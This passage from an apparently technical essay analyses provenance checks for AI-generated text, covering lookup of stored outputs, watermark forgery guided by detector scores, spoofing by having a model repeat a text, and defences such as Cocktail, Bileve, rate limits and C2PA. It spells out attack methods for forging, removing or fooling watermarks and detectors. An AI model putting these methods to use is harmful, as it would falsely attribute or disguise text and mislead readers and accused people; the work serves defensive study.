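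Thornton then let the attacker optimise for both scores at once, and between 20 and 44 percent of attacks succeeded, although in a smaller collection of 2,000 documents. Combining the scores made no difference in a sample of Wikipedia articles, where the search returned the planted documents in all 25 attacks. In a search ranking, a planted document only has to score higher than the other documents, whereas a provenance check can reject every document. Thornton's system also used a weighted average, which lets a very high embedding score make up for a low word score. A check with a separate threshold for each score doesn't allow this, so it should be stricter.

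The number of paraphrases missed by requiring both checks seems tolerable. BM25 detected 96.2 percent of heavily paraphrased GPT-3.5 answers and P-SP detected 85.1 percent, so requiring both at the same thresholds would have detected between 81.3 and 85.1 percent. This would also have produced fewer false positives than either check alone, so the provider could lower both thresholds somewhat. However, a BM25 threshold low enough to catch heavy paraphrases also lets an attacker choose more words freely. A translation into another language would fail the BM25 check almost completely, because that check compares words.

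A second model could also read the submitted text and the closest stored output together before the check accepts a match. Gupta and colleagues found that this kind of added step greatly reduced the effect of their nonsense text. But the paraphrase models that Song and colleagues fooled also read both texts together, so the step helps mainly when the attacker can't run the second model.

Requiring shared words does very little against edits that reverse the meaning, because these keep nearly all the words. An attacker may only have to reorder them. If the model wrote that the mayor sued the developer, the attacker can write that the developer sued the mayor, and the word overlap is exactly 1. An ordinary encoder would probably give the two versions of a long article almost the same embedding. Comparing sequences of words would pick up the swap, but in a 300-word article it changes only a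 handful of sequences, far fewer than a paraphrase that keeps the meaning does.

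## Using the checker's answers to guide the edits

An attacker who can submit texts to a check can make an edit, look at the answer and decide what to change next, instead of guessing which edits will pass. A similarity score shows him whether each edit helped. A yes or no shows only which side of the threshold the text is on, and a check that returns the matching entry reveals the stored text itself.

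### Counting the queries

Suppose the record holds one five-word sentence, and an attacker trying to find it has four candidates for each word. This leaves 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sentences. The check accepts a submission if at most one word is wrong.

If the check returns the closest entry, he needs one query. If it returns the number of correct words, he can work on one position at a time, replacing the word and seeing whether the number rises, falls or stays the same. Two replacements are always enough to find the correct word at a position, so he needs at most 11 queries, including the first.

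If the checker answers only yes or no, he learns little from most answers. Each submission tests one sentence and the 15 others that differ from it in a single word, so he may need 64 attempts to get a yes, even if he chooses them perfectly. He then needs up to six more queries to find and correct the wrong word.

| Answer to each query | Most queries needed, five words | Most queries needed, ten words |
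|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | about 70 | over 33,000 |
| Number of correct words | 11 | 21 |
| Which words are correct | 3 | 3 |
| The stored sentence | 1 | 1 |

In *Exploit the Leak*, Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023) worked out how many queries an attacker needs to fool a biometric system, which compares a fresh scan of a face or finger with a stored template. If the system answers only yes or no, the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the template. If it returns a distance, the number grows in proportion to the length, and if it reveals which positions are wrong, the number doesn't depend on the length. A check that highlights the matching words in a submitted text therefore reveals more than one that returns a score.

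Durbet and colleagues also considered systems that reveal details only after a match. An attacker must still find the first match without those details, which takes an exponential number of guesses.

### Starting from an accepted text

A spoofer can usually start from a text that the check accepts, by asking the model for an output. Suppose he has a list of 20 changes he wants to make, with the most important first. If every further change lowers the similarity, five yes-or-no answers are enough to find how many he can make before the check rejects the text, because each answer halves the remaining range. If the check also returned a score, he could learn which changes lower the similarity most, using one query per change.

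He may need even fewer queries than that. A piggyback spoofer has a copy of the one entry he needs, so if the provider uses a public encoder such as P-SP, he can compute the cosine himself. The other entries can only raise the score, so he lacks only the threshold. He still can't reproduce the whole check on his own computer because the record is private, which Krishna and colleagues argue gives lookup an advantage over other detectors. A private encoder would make him depend more on the check's answers.

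### Reconstructing a stored embedding

An attacker who can ask often enough can learn a lot from yes-or-no answers. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, used such answers to recover the stored templates of face recognition systems. A template is an embedding of 512 numbers. Some of these systems accept a face if its cosine with the template reaches a threshold, which is the same rule a near-match check uses.

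The accepted embeddings form a cone around the stored one. The attacker first tries faces until the system wrongly accepts one, which takes about 1,000 attempts if it wrongly accepts one face in 1,000. He then moves from that face's embedding in a random direction until he is outside the cone, and repeatedly halves the distance between an accepted point and a rejected one. After 20 halvings he has a point almost exactly on the boundary, where the cosine similarity to the stored embedding equals the threshold. Each such point gives him one linear equation for the stored embedding's 512 unknown numbers, so 512 points are enough to solve for all of them.

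The total is 11,240 queries (1,000 + 20 × 512). The reconstruction error was below 1 percent of the threshold in 97.6 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the system. Using an image generator to restrict the search to plausible faces reduced the total to about 2,000 queries. Using similarity scores, Rahimi and colleagues needed only about 50.

These numbers don't carry over directly to text. The face attack can submit any embedding, but a lookup's users submit text, and there may be no text whose embedding lies at the right point. A record also has many entries, so successive queries may test the boundaries of different entries.

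The public log of Brimhall and colleagues is closer to the biometric case. In their search, the investigator computes the fingerprint himself and looks up selections of its bits, so he could submit a fingerprint that doesn't come from any text. The log returns the complete fingerprint for each matching entry.

### Forging a watermark with a public detector

A score can also help an attacker who has no real output to start from. Pang and colleagues tested this with a watermark detection service. They assumed that ordinary users can query the service, that it returns a confidence score, and that the number of queries allowed is proportional to the length of the text. The attacker writes the text with his own small model, which generates several candidates for each word. He uses the detector's scores to favour the candidates that look watermarked, without ever learning the secret key.

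With Llama-2-7B as the attacker's model, detectors accepted 98 percent of the forged texts as watermarked for KGW and Unigram, and 85 percent for Exp. The attack took about 590 queries for a 200-token text, or just under three per token. That is far more than piggyback spoofing needs, but the provider's model writes none of the text, so its refusals don't limit the topic.

More exact answers make forging easier. *VOW*, by Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a detection protocol that tells users whether each token is on the green list. If half of all tokens are green and the attacker considers up to five candidates per position, he finds a green one 97 percent of the time, using an average of 1.94 queries per position. The protocol includes a cryptographic proof that the service answered honestly, but forged text passes even when it does.

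Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of different detector outputs in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* They tried to add a watermark to 1,000 human-written answers from an internet forum, with the detector's false positive rate set to 0.1 percent. When the detector returned only yes or no, no method succeeded more than 1.1 percent of the time, which is close to chance. When it returned a score for every token, using those scores to guide rephrasing succeeded for up to 78.6 percent of the answers.

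The overall score for a text was about as useful to an attacker as the token scores. An attacker can submit the text with and without a certain token and estimate that token's contribution from the difference. Hiding the token scores therefore gains a provider little if it still publishes the overall score.

The good result for yes-or-no answers applies to a forger who starts with human text and keeps getting a no. A piggyback spoofer starts with a yes and learns from the first no that he has gone too far. Someone removing a watermark can use the answers in the same way, but the spoofer wants to stop just before the boundary. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes how the answers can guide watermark removal from computer code. For a file with 10 to 30 editable places, the number of queries needed is proportional to the number of places. A cryptographic proof that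 hides the key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only the checker's answer.

Milis and colleagues also propose a way to publish a detector with less risk. The provider watermarks each text with two keys and releases only one. A forger who follows the public detector raises the score for the public key but not for the private one, and the provider can test for this imbalance. This check caught most forgeries, but a forger who stopped soon after reaching a positive result still got past both tests in up to 44.7 percent of attempts.

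### Noise that repetition cannot remove

Pang and colleagues propose adding noise to the score so that a user can't see the effect of changing one token. If the noise changed with every query, a user could submit the same text 100 times and average the scores, which would cut the noise to a tenth. They therefore compute the noise from a secret key and the submitted text, so the same text always gets the same noise and repeating the query reveals nothing new.

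The noise has to be large compared with the effect of a single token. With KGW, replacing a token can change whether it and the next token count as green. For a text of 200 tokens, this moves the z-score by at most

2 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 0.28

Pang and colleagues set the noise parameter to 4. If that means the noise's standard deviation is four times the largest effect one token can have on the score, the standard deviation is about 1.1. Noise of that size hides the effect of individual tokens well but is small enough that most watermarked texts still score above the threshold of 4.

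In their test, the forger's success rate fell from 98 percent to zero, while the detector's share of wrong answers rose from 1.8 to 2.8 percent. This is a good trade for a public tool, though the added errors matter more if a school acts on them.

Pang and colleagues note that an attacker could change several tokens at once to produce a larger effect, though this would take many more queries. The attacker could probably also average the checker's answers over slightly different texts, because each text gets its own noise. The defence works less well against people who want to remove a watermark, since choosing tokens almost at random already removes much of it.

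For a lookup, adding noise to the scores should help against an attacker who can learn about a private encoder only from those scores. It doesn't help if the attacker can compute the similarity himself. It also can't protect someone whose exact text is in the record, because noise large enough to make the check miss an exact match would also make it miss genuine outputs.

### Rate limits and restricted access

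Krishna and colleagues suggest four safeguards against repeated queries. The provider could open the check only to verified users such as teachers, limit how often they can query it, answer only yes or no, and search past queries for signs that someone is adjusting a text step by step. Brimhall and colleagues allow for dishonest investigators who choose each query based on earlier answers, but similarly assume that these investigators are "rate-limited and closely monitored".

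An attacker with many accounts can get around a simple rate limit. At 20 queries a day per account, the 590 queries of the watermark forgery would take one account a month, but 30 accounts could make them in a day. Limits per internet address, which Krishna and colleagues mention, have the same weakness, because addresses are easy to change. Pang and colleagues therefore recommend verifying users' identities as well.

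Verification is probably the strongest of these measures against repeated queries, because it makes each extra account harder to get. But it also shuts out many people with a legitimate reason to use the check, including authors who want to know whether their own work would match. Knott and colleagues wanted detectors to be free to the public. A verified teacher can also still misuse an account or lose control of it.

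If the checker answers only yes or no, each query reveals less, however many accounts the attacker has. This measure is easy to adopt and seems clearly worth taking, but the attacker can still find a threshold with a few such answers.

Monitoring can work across accounts, because guided editing produces long runs of nearly identical texts. A provider can find these runs by comparing new queries with old ones, using the same software that compares queries with stored outputs. But honest users produce such runs too. An author may check each draft of a chapter, and hundreds of people may submit the same leaked email. The provider would also have to keep the queries, which would create a second store of private text.

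None of these safeguards helps when an attacker has already had the model repeat the target text. In the teacher's case, the classmate never has to use the check. The teacher submits the essay once, from a verified account and within any limit, so the query doesn't look suspicious. Restricting access might even hurt the student, because people may trust a result more if it comes from a tool reserved for professionals.

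### What the answers reveal about other users

A wrongly accused author would want to see the entry that matched her text. If someone had the model copy her essay, the entry's date or wording might clear her. But if the match is accidental, the entry belongs to a stranger's conversation, and the provider can't easily tell an honest author from someone trying to obtain private text. Showing her only the entry's date would reveal much less.

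Even a yes-or-no answer from the checker can reveal private information. Suppose a reporter suspects that a company is about to dismiss its finance director. He writes the announcement he expects and submits it to the checker. A yes suggests that someone used the model to draft a similar one. He can also try different names, and if the text is close enough to the threshold, only the right name will produce a match.

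Krishna and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that providers discourage users from entering sensitive data and remove private details from what they store. But removing names would probably make the check less accurate, because names are among the rare words that let BM25 match a heavy paraphrase to its original.

People who submit texts for checking also have an interest in privacy. Luan and colleagues point out that organisations have to upload confidential documents to Google to check them for its SynthID watermark. Their own protocol hides the text from the detection service, but this also prevents the service from detecting a run of similar texts, which makes abuse harder to stop.

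Storing embeddings instead of text doesn't solve the privacy problem. Brimhall and colleagues cite work by Morris and others showing that a program can often reconstruct a text from its embedding. Brimhall's group did this with high accuracy for the sentence-by-sentence embeddings in their own system. A stolen collection of embeddings could therefore expose much of what users and the model wrote.

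The waterlog stores 1,024-bit fingerprints, which keep less detail than the embeddings, but Brimhall and colleagues treat them as potentially reversible too. They consider this acceptable because the log hides the prompt and the user's identity behind a commitment. That seems too optimistic for outputs such as a letter to a landlord or a summary of medical results, where the text itself may identify the person. An auditor who copies the fingerprints could also use his own computer, where no rate limit applies, to test guesses about what people had written.

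## Checks that tell an unaltered output from an altered one

A near-match check can accept both text the model wrote and text someone made by editing the model's output. If someone falsifies the dose in a leaflet the model wrote, a yes is correct about where the leaflet came from, but most readers will think the model gave that dose. Raising the threshold can't separate the two cases, so several newer designs test separately where a text came from and whether anyone has changed it.

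### Digital signatures

A digital signature can prove that a text is unaltered. The provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. For each output, it computes a hash of the text and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the text, but nobody without the private key can practically produce a valid signature for a different text.

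Any edit, even an added comma, makes the signature invalid. An invalid signature doesn't show how much the text has changed, because a signature copied onto an unrelated text fails in the same way. The reader learns nothing from a missing signature, since anyone can delete one. A valid signature proves only that the provider's system signed those words. If a classmate had the model repeat an essay the student wrote, the provider would sign that essay too.

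The signature must also stay attached to the text. A PDF can store one alongside its text, but plain text consists only of characters. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed records of origin to media files. Its version for plain text hides the record in invisible characters. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain that the scheme uses 256 such characters, one for each possible byte value. The record can survive copying and pasting, but any program that strips invisible characters removes the signature. The scheme also breaks the Unicode standard's rules for these characters.

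### Bileve: a signature carried by the words

A provider can also embed the signature in the model's choice of words. In the simplest version, the provider's system signs the first part of an output and converts the signature into zeros and ones. A hash function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary, and the model has to pick its next tokens so that their values match the signature in order.

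In *Bileve*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this with OPT-1.3B, a small and already old model. The signature was valid for all unedited texts and for none after random edits to 10 percent of the tokens. They therefore added a second signal that survives edits better. Bileve ranks the candidates for each token mainly by probability and slightly by a sequence of random numbers, then picks the highest-ranked candidate that carries the required bit. If the signature fails, the detector can still test whether the text follows the random sequence. This test recognised at least 99.8 percent of the edited texts, with no false positives.

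A text that follows the sequence but has a broken signature is an altered output, and a text that fails both tests comes from somewhere else. If the signature is valid but the content looks suspicious, the provider can test each segment against the sequence. A segment that fits poorly suggests that someone swapped words without breaking the signature. If every segment fits, the model probably did write the harmful text, and the provider should review its safety measures.

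The segment test is necessary because the signature certifies only the opening of the text, 44 tokens in the experiments. The later tokens only carry the signature's bits. About half of the possible replacements for such a token have the same bit as the original, and an attacker can find them because the hash function is public. Zhou and colleagues showed in one example that their test exposes such swaps, but a single changed word would be much harder to detect. The provider also runs the test only once it is suspicious.

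Feng and colleagues later ran the published code on another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the signature failed on 91.1 percent of unaltered texts. Bileve signs the model's tokens, but the detector receives ordinary text and may split it into different tokens. For example, the model might have written "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the detector reads it as one. When Feng and colleagues supplied the original tokens, every signature was valid.

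The writing also got worse. Feng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 62.2, compared with 10.3 for their own method. Perplexity measures how poorly another model predicts a text, and a high value often means awkward writing. Checking one text took 144 seconds. Zhou and colleagues had also measured a higher perplexity, but human readers in their test noticed no loss of quality.

### Cocktail: two watermarks in every token

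Feng and colleagues' own method, Cocktail (August 2026), replaces the signature with two watermarks. A robust watermark survives edits and shows where the text came from, while a fragile one breaks when someone changes the text.

Both watermarks divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, as KGW does, but each has its own secret key. Each division depends on the preceding text in what is called the seeding window. The robust watermark's window is only the previous token, so changing one word alters only a couple of divisions. The fragile watermark's window is everything written so far, so changing one word alters every division after it, and the rest of the text matches that watermark only by chance.

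The model applies the watermarks in 30 rounds for each token. If p(x) is the probability of token x before a round and q is the total probability of all green tokens, the new probability is

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − q)

where g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the next word is "grey" with a probability of 0.6 or "overcast" with 0.4. If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 0.64 and that of "grey" falls to 0.36. If only "grey" is green, it rises to 0.84. If both words have the same colour, nothing changes. These four cases are equally likely, and the average probability of "grey" across them is still 0.6. The watermark therefore doesn't favour any word in the long run, which helps preserve the quality of the writing.

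Each round belongs to one of the two watermarks. Feng and colleagues tried one, two and four robust rounds for each fragile round. For each watermark, the detector counts the green results over all tokens and rounds and converts the count into a z-score, as in KGW.

If the robust score is at or below its threshold, the verdict is "no watermark". If it is above the threshold, a high fragile score means "intact" and a low one means "tampered". The robust score has to be checked first because human text, like tampered text, has a low fragile score.

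Before computing either watermark, the system normalises the text. It removes invisible characters, ignores capitalisation and extra spaces, and treats lookalike letters from other alphabets as the same letter. The detector does the same, so changes that a reader can't see don't count as tampering. This also avoids most of Bileve's trouble with tokens.

### How well Cocktail detects tampering

Feng and colleagues ran the same tampering tests on Cocktail as on KGW, Unigram, SynthID and SIR, again using Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B. For each model, they generated 500 texts from each of two sets of prompts, one taken from news-like web pages and one made up of questions that call for long answers. They also tested attribution on texts that had been paraphrased or translated into French and back.

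The table below gives the results for the news texts from Llama, in percent. The first three columns of figures show the share of texts attributed to the model, and the last two show the share of altered texts that the detector recognised as altered. Each test allowed a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Translated | Sentiment reversed | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
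| Unigram | 99.8 | 98.2 | 78.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| SynthID | 100.0 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Cocktail, ratio 1:1 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 93.2 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Cocktail, ratio 4:1 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 89.5 |

The 89.5 percent in the last row is Cocktail's worst tamper-detection result in any setting. The best result for any of the four older watermarks is 23.1 percent.

Its attribution is good but not the best. Across all settings it recognised 99.7 to 100 percent of unaltered texts, 78.9 to 92.4 percent of paraphrased ones and 84.0 to 97.4 percent of translated ones. The 4:1 version, usually the best of the three at attribution, beat all four older watermarks in only one of the eight comparisons on paraphrased or translated text. Against paraphrasing it was 1 to 7 points behind Unigram. That seems a small sacrifice for the gain in tamper detection, and perplexity was about the same as for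 the other watermarks.

In one example, changing nine of 200 words turned a cheerful article about tiki bars into a gloomy one. The robust score dropped only slightly, from 11.29 to 10.63, but the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78. An ordinary watermark check would have accepted the altered text.

The tests probably overstate how well Cocktail would detect a single changed word. If someone replaces 5 percent of the tokens at random, the first change comes after about 20 tokens on average, and almost all of the fragile watermark is lost. An attacker who needs to change only one word can choose one near the end. Changing only the 150th of 200 tokens would leave about three quarters of the fragile score, or roughly 7.2 in the tiki example, and the text might still count as intact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits in the final tokens affect only the end of the fragile signal, and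 suggest scoring the last part of the text separately.

### What a "tampered" verdict leaves unknown

"Tampered" means that the text carries the robust watermark but too little of the fragile one. Readers can't tell from this verdict which words changed, who changed them or whether the meaning is different. For example, the verdict is the same whether a pharmacist corrects a dose or an attacker falsifies one.

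A detector may also classify an accurate quotation from a model as tampered with. If a journalist copies the second half of an answer word for word, the detector doesn't have the first half, so it computes the wrong divisions for the fragile watermark.

The model may also have written none of the text. An attacker who learns the robust watermark by querying the model can write new text that carries it. Feng and colleagues point out that the fragile watermark is much harder to learn, so the check would label these forgeries tampered rather than intact. This is an improvement, but the verdict still attributes the text to the model, so a provider should avoid saying that "tampered" means "our model wrote most of this".

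Some watermarks can also show where text has been edited. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) describes one that does this with fixed patterns of word groups.

*Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) divides the output into blocks of seven tokens, with a separator word after each block. Each token stands for a 0 or a 1, and the model steers each block towards one of ten permitted patterns, out of 128 possible. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token usually breaks the block's pattern, so a reader can see where to look for the change.

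In its strongest setting, Anchor-ECC flagged about 99.7 percent of edited blocks, with a false alarm rate of up to 7.6 percent. If that rate applies to each block, an unedited 300-token text would have about three of its 37 blocks falsely flagged. Replacing a word with one that stands for the same bit leaves the pattern intact, so "once" could still be changed to "twice" unnoticed.

### Searching for a candidate, then comparing the texts

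A watermark detector has only the final text, as *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) notes, so it has to infer edits. Lin and colleagues propose a watermark that lets the detector recover the model's original wording. An instructor, for example, could then see what a student started from. Their construction handles replaced characters but not inserted or deleted ones. A provider that records full outputs has a much easier task because it already has the original.

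A provider that stores its model's outputs can use similarity only to find the one closest to the text in question. Its system then normalises both texts and checks whether they are identical. If they aren't, it lines them up word by word and reports the differences. Plagiarism software has long shown matches side by side in much the same way.

Suppose the model wrote this sentence in a leaflet:

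"Stop taking the tablets if you notice a rash, and call your doctor the same day."

An attacker changes the first word:

"Keep taking the tablets if you notice a rash, and call your doctor the same day."

The two sentences share 15 of 16 words, so their word overlap is 0.94, and a check with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the altered one. In a 300-word leaflet with no other changes, the overlap would be 0.997. Comparing the leaflet with the stored output would instead show that they match except for one word, which is "Stop" in the stored text and "Keep" in the leaflet. A reader could then see that the model gave the opposite advice.

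To find the differences, a program computes the smallest number of edits that turn one text into the other. If D(i, j) is that number for the first i words of the stored text and the first j words of the submitted one, then

D(i, j) = min(D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c)

where c is 0 if the two words at these positions are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a word, insert one, or keep or replace one. For the two sentences above, the result is 1. Two 300-word texts need 90,000 of these small steps, which a computer finishes almost at once. The method also takes account of word order, so it would report the swap of the mayor and the developer that word overlap misses.

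Comparing a text word by word with the stored output also works well against deliberately built collisions, because an unrelated text with a similar embedding would differ from the output in nearly every word. The comparison would show an accurate excerpt as an unchanged passage of a longer output, whereas Cocktail would probably classify the excerpt as tampered.

The comparison is less useful for heavy paraphrases, because it would show that most of the words differ, as it would for a human essay on the same subject. The reader would still have to rely on the similarity score or judge the resemblance personally. The comparison also doesn't help the student whose classmate had the model repeat the essay, because it would correctly show an exact match.

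The main problem is privacy, because to show that "Stop" became "Keep", the provider has to reveal part of a stored output, which may come from a stranger's conversation. Marking only the changed positions would reveal less, but a patient user could still guess the missing words one at a time. A provider could instead store a hash of each sentence, computed with a secret key, and report only how many sentences match. For a 20-sentence leaflet, "19 of 20 unchanged" would be a useful warning that reveals little. This method would work badly for anyone who had made small corrections throughout.

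### How C2PA treats fingerprint matches

C2PA makes a similar distinction in its rules for files. A "hard binding" is a cryptographic hash that ties a signed record to one exact file. A "soft binding" is a fingerprint or watermark that can still identify a photo after a website has shrunk it and removed its record. Software uses the soft binding to look up a copy of the record in an online store.

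Version 2.3 of the specification requires a hard binding in every standard record and states that a soft binding "shall not be used as a hard binding". A fingerprint match therefore can't replace the exact hash as proof that a file is unaltered.

According to C2PA's implementation guidance, different content may produce the same fingerprint, either by accident or because someone attacked the fingerprinting method. The guidance therefore says that matches "should be verified", for example by a person who compares the photo with a thumbnail stored in the record, but it doesn't require this. C2PA's lookup interface fits this approach because it returns a list of possible records, ten by default for a fingerprint query, and lets the user choose.

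The guidance also describes an automatic check for watermarks. Someone could copy a watermark from one picture onto another, so the record can include a fingerprint of the original. Comparing the picture with that fingerprint should expose a watermark on the wrong picture, but a fingerprint that tolerates some changes may well miss a small edit.

A person can compare two photos at a glance, but few people would notice if one word differed between two copies of a long leaflet. A manual review of text would need the kind of word-by-word comparison described above.

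### Showing matches instead of a verdict

*Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo addressed to the US standards agency NIST, proposes leaving more of the judgement to readers. A reader who highlights a passage would see, within one click, any available information about its origin and a list of websites with exactly the same text. The memo calls this "fuzzy" because even an exact match doesn't always establish the text's origin.

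For example, someone who highlights a claim that ginger works far better than chemotherapy might find it only on fact-checking sites and in social media posts. The memo cites research in which people responded better to information they could weigh for themselves than to a label. It also suggests that AI companies could let search engines index the outputs of their free models. A matching output would then appear at the top of the list with a label such as "ChatGPT Record" and the date of the conversation.

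Showing the reader every matching source would handle some spoofs better than a verdict does. If an attacker had a chatbot repeat a newspaper article, the reader would probably see the article as well as the chatbot record. But for an unpublished essay, the chatbot record might be the only match. If someone changed one word in a leaflet, a search for the altered sentence would find nothing, but the sentences around it would still match.

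Publishing outputs carries much greater privacy risks than keeping a private record. The memo proposes publishing only outputs and removing personal details, but says people might still work out who the user was from the answers. It suggests removing precise locations and shuffling the answers within a conversation. Users could ask for removal on privacy grounds or choose whether to take part, though the memo says relying on consent could make the matches much less reliable. Competitors could train their own models on the published outputs.

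A public index would also help piggyback spoofers, who could search billions of existing outputs for the best starting point instead of asking the model for new ones.

### The defences compared

Most of these designs deal with edits. Having the model repeat a text is a separate problem that mainly affects checks that rely on stored outputs. For these checks, the most useful combination is probably leaving copied prompts out of the record and comparing the texts after each search, since the two measures cover different attacks.

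| Design | Attacks it stops or exposes | Attacks it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any edit; collisions | Having the model repeat a text | Fails on every edited copy; easy to remove |
| Bileve | Most edits; repeated texts | Replacement words that keep the signature's bits | Higher perplexity; slow; fails on most unaltered texts in practice |
| Cocktail | Edits that start early in the text; repeated texts | Edits near the end | Accurate excerpts can count as tampered; weak on short or predictable text |
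| Anchor-ECC | Most edits, with their location; repeated texts | Replacement words that keep the pattern | False alarms; tight limits on word choice |
| Search, then comparison | Edits; collisions | Having the model repeat a text | The provider stores full outputs and reveals parts of them |
| Manual review of soft-binding matches | Collisions | Small edits that the reviewer overlooks; repeated texts | Reviewers' time |
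| Public list of exact matches | Edits within the matched passage | Having the model repeat an unpublished text | Users' privacy; misses paraphrases |
| Encoder trained to react to meaning | Inserted hate speech; many reversals of sentiment | Changed numbers and dates; repeated texts | May reject honest corrections |
| Requiring shared words | Most collisions | Small edits; repeated texts | Misses translations and some paraphrases |
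| Noise, yes-or-no answers and rate limits | Forgery guided by many queries | Edits that need few queries; repeated texts | More wrong answers; less access for honest users |
| Leaving copied prompts out of the record | Simple requests to repeat a text | Requests that go through a translation or an outline; edits | The provider has to compare each prompt with its output |

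## What a positive match can prove in practice

Whichever defences a provider adopts, someone still has to interpret a positive match. A near match doesn't establish that a student cheated or that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, though a teacher or a newspaper may draw those conclusions from it.

### Four claims behind a yes

People may take a yes to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

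| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model produced this exact text | An identical stored output, or a valid signature from the provider |
| The model produced a similar text, at some date, for some account | A near match in a record that nobody has tampered with |
| The submitted text comes from that output | Dates showing that the output came first, signs that the writer had seen it, and shared details that chance or a common source can't explain |
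| The model is responsible for what the text says | The unaltered output and the prompt that led to it |

A near match alone supports only the claim that the model produced a text the check counts as similar, and an attacker can construct an unrelated text that the check will count as similar too. If the check returns only a yes, the reader also can't tell which account received the model's text or when.

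To show that the submitted text comes from the model's output, one has to rule out other reasons for the resemblance. The model may have copied the text, both may draw on the same source, or they may be alike by chance. The similarity score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so odd details are more useful. If an essay cites a journal article that doesn't exist, and the model cited the same article a week earlier, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

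Responsibility is partly a legal and moral question. If a user pastes in a libel and the model repeats it word for word, the model has produced the text, but the user made the accusation. Anthropic writes that its watermark doesn't indicate authorship or change who is legally responsible for an output. Article 50(4) of the AI Act also takes human responsibility into account. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

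### Text checks and rules in late 2026

No major provider seems to offer a lookup of stored outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have text detectors, but these look for watermarks and are open only to selected users. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says its text detector is in private preview for some businesses and for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies. Anthropic's public tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, doesn't check text. Most people can't test a text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Rijo reports that OpenAI admits researchers and expert organisations to its detector case by case.

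Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's watermark detector can trace a text to a particular conversation. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, without revealing the user or the prompt, and Claude's watermark contains no information about either.

The legal pressure to check text comes mainly from Europe. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark outputs, including text, in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. The methods they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't mention logging or fingerprinting. California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires large providers to offer a free detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text.

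Those details are in the code of practice, whose final version came out on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to show that their own measures are adequate. The law firm Cobalt adds that providers don't have to mark text that was already in circulation before 2 August 2026, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that an older document wasn't AI-generated.

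The European Commission's code treats logging and fingerprinting as optional, so most of its rules on detectors concern marks. Detectors must be free for most users, but companies may limit text watermark detection to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable. Each result must indicate, as far as technically feasible, whether it relies on metadata, a watermark or another technique, which should help readers tell a lookup match from a watermark. The code calls for low error rates on varied samples but doesn't specify a figure.

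The code requires signatories to assess spoofing attacks such as copying or modifying a mark, and it encourages rate limits. Signatories decide which attacks are plausible for their own service. A company could probably meet these requirements without testing what happens when someone has its model repeat an essay, because that attack doesn't alter a mark.

The code's privacy rules also require deleting evidence that could expose a spoofer. A signatory must delete a submitted text immediately after checking it and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. This seems to rule out searching past queries for someone who is adjusting a text step by step, as Krishna and colleagues had suggested. Because a log may contain only outputs, there may also be no record of the prompt and account behind a disputed match.

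These rules protect users' privacy, but a provider that follows them may be able to tell a student that her essay matches an output without being able to tell her who requested it.

### A student accused of cheating

If the teacher's lookup matches an essay with a stored output, the first thing to find out is when the model produced that output. If the model produced it after the student handed in the essay, it can't be the source. If the output came earlier, the case depends on who asked for it and what they typed.

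A prompt from the student's own account that contains only the assignment question would be strong evidence of cheating. If the prompt came from a classmate's account and contained the whole essay, it would suggest a spoof, because the model copied a text that already existed. The prompt would not show who wrote that text.

The student may also have pasted in her own essay and asked for better grammar. The match is then correct, and the dispute is about whether the school allows such help. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI was concerned its watermark detector might unfairly target non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

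The school often can't get the prompt or the account, because the provider doesn't have them or won't disclose them. It then has to rely on evidence from the student. An online word processor may keep a version history that shows the essay growing over several evenings, with dates the student can't easily change. She could have slowly typed out a chatbot's essay, but a history with abandoned paragraphs and reordered arguments would be tedious to fake. The teacher can also ask her to explain a difficult passage, or compare the essay with work she wrote in class.

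None of this evidence is conclusive. For example, a nervous student may explain her own essay badly. If the evidence fits both cheating and a spoof, the school has no good basis for punishing her.

### A provider blamed for a harmful passage

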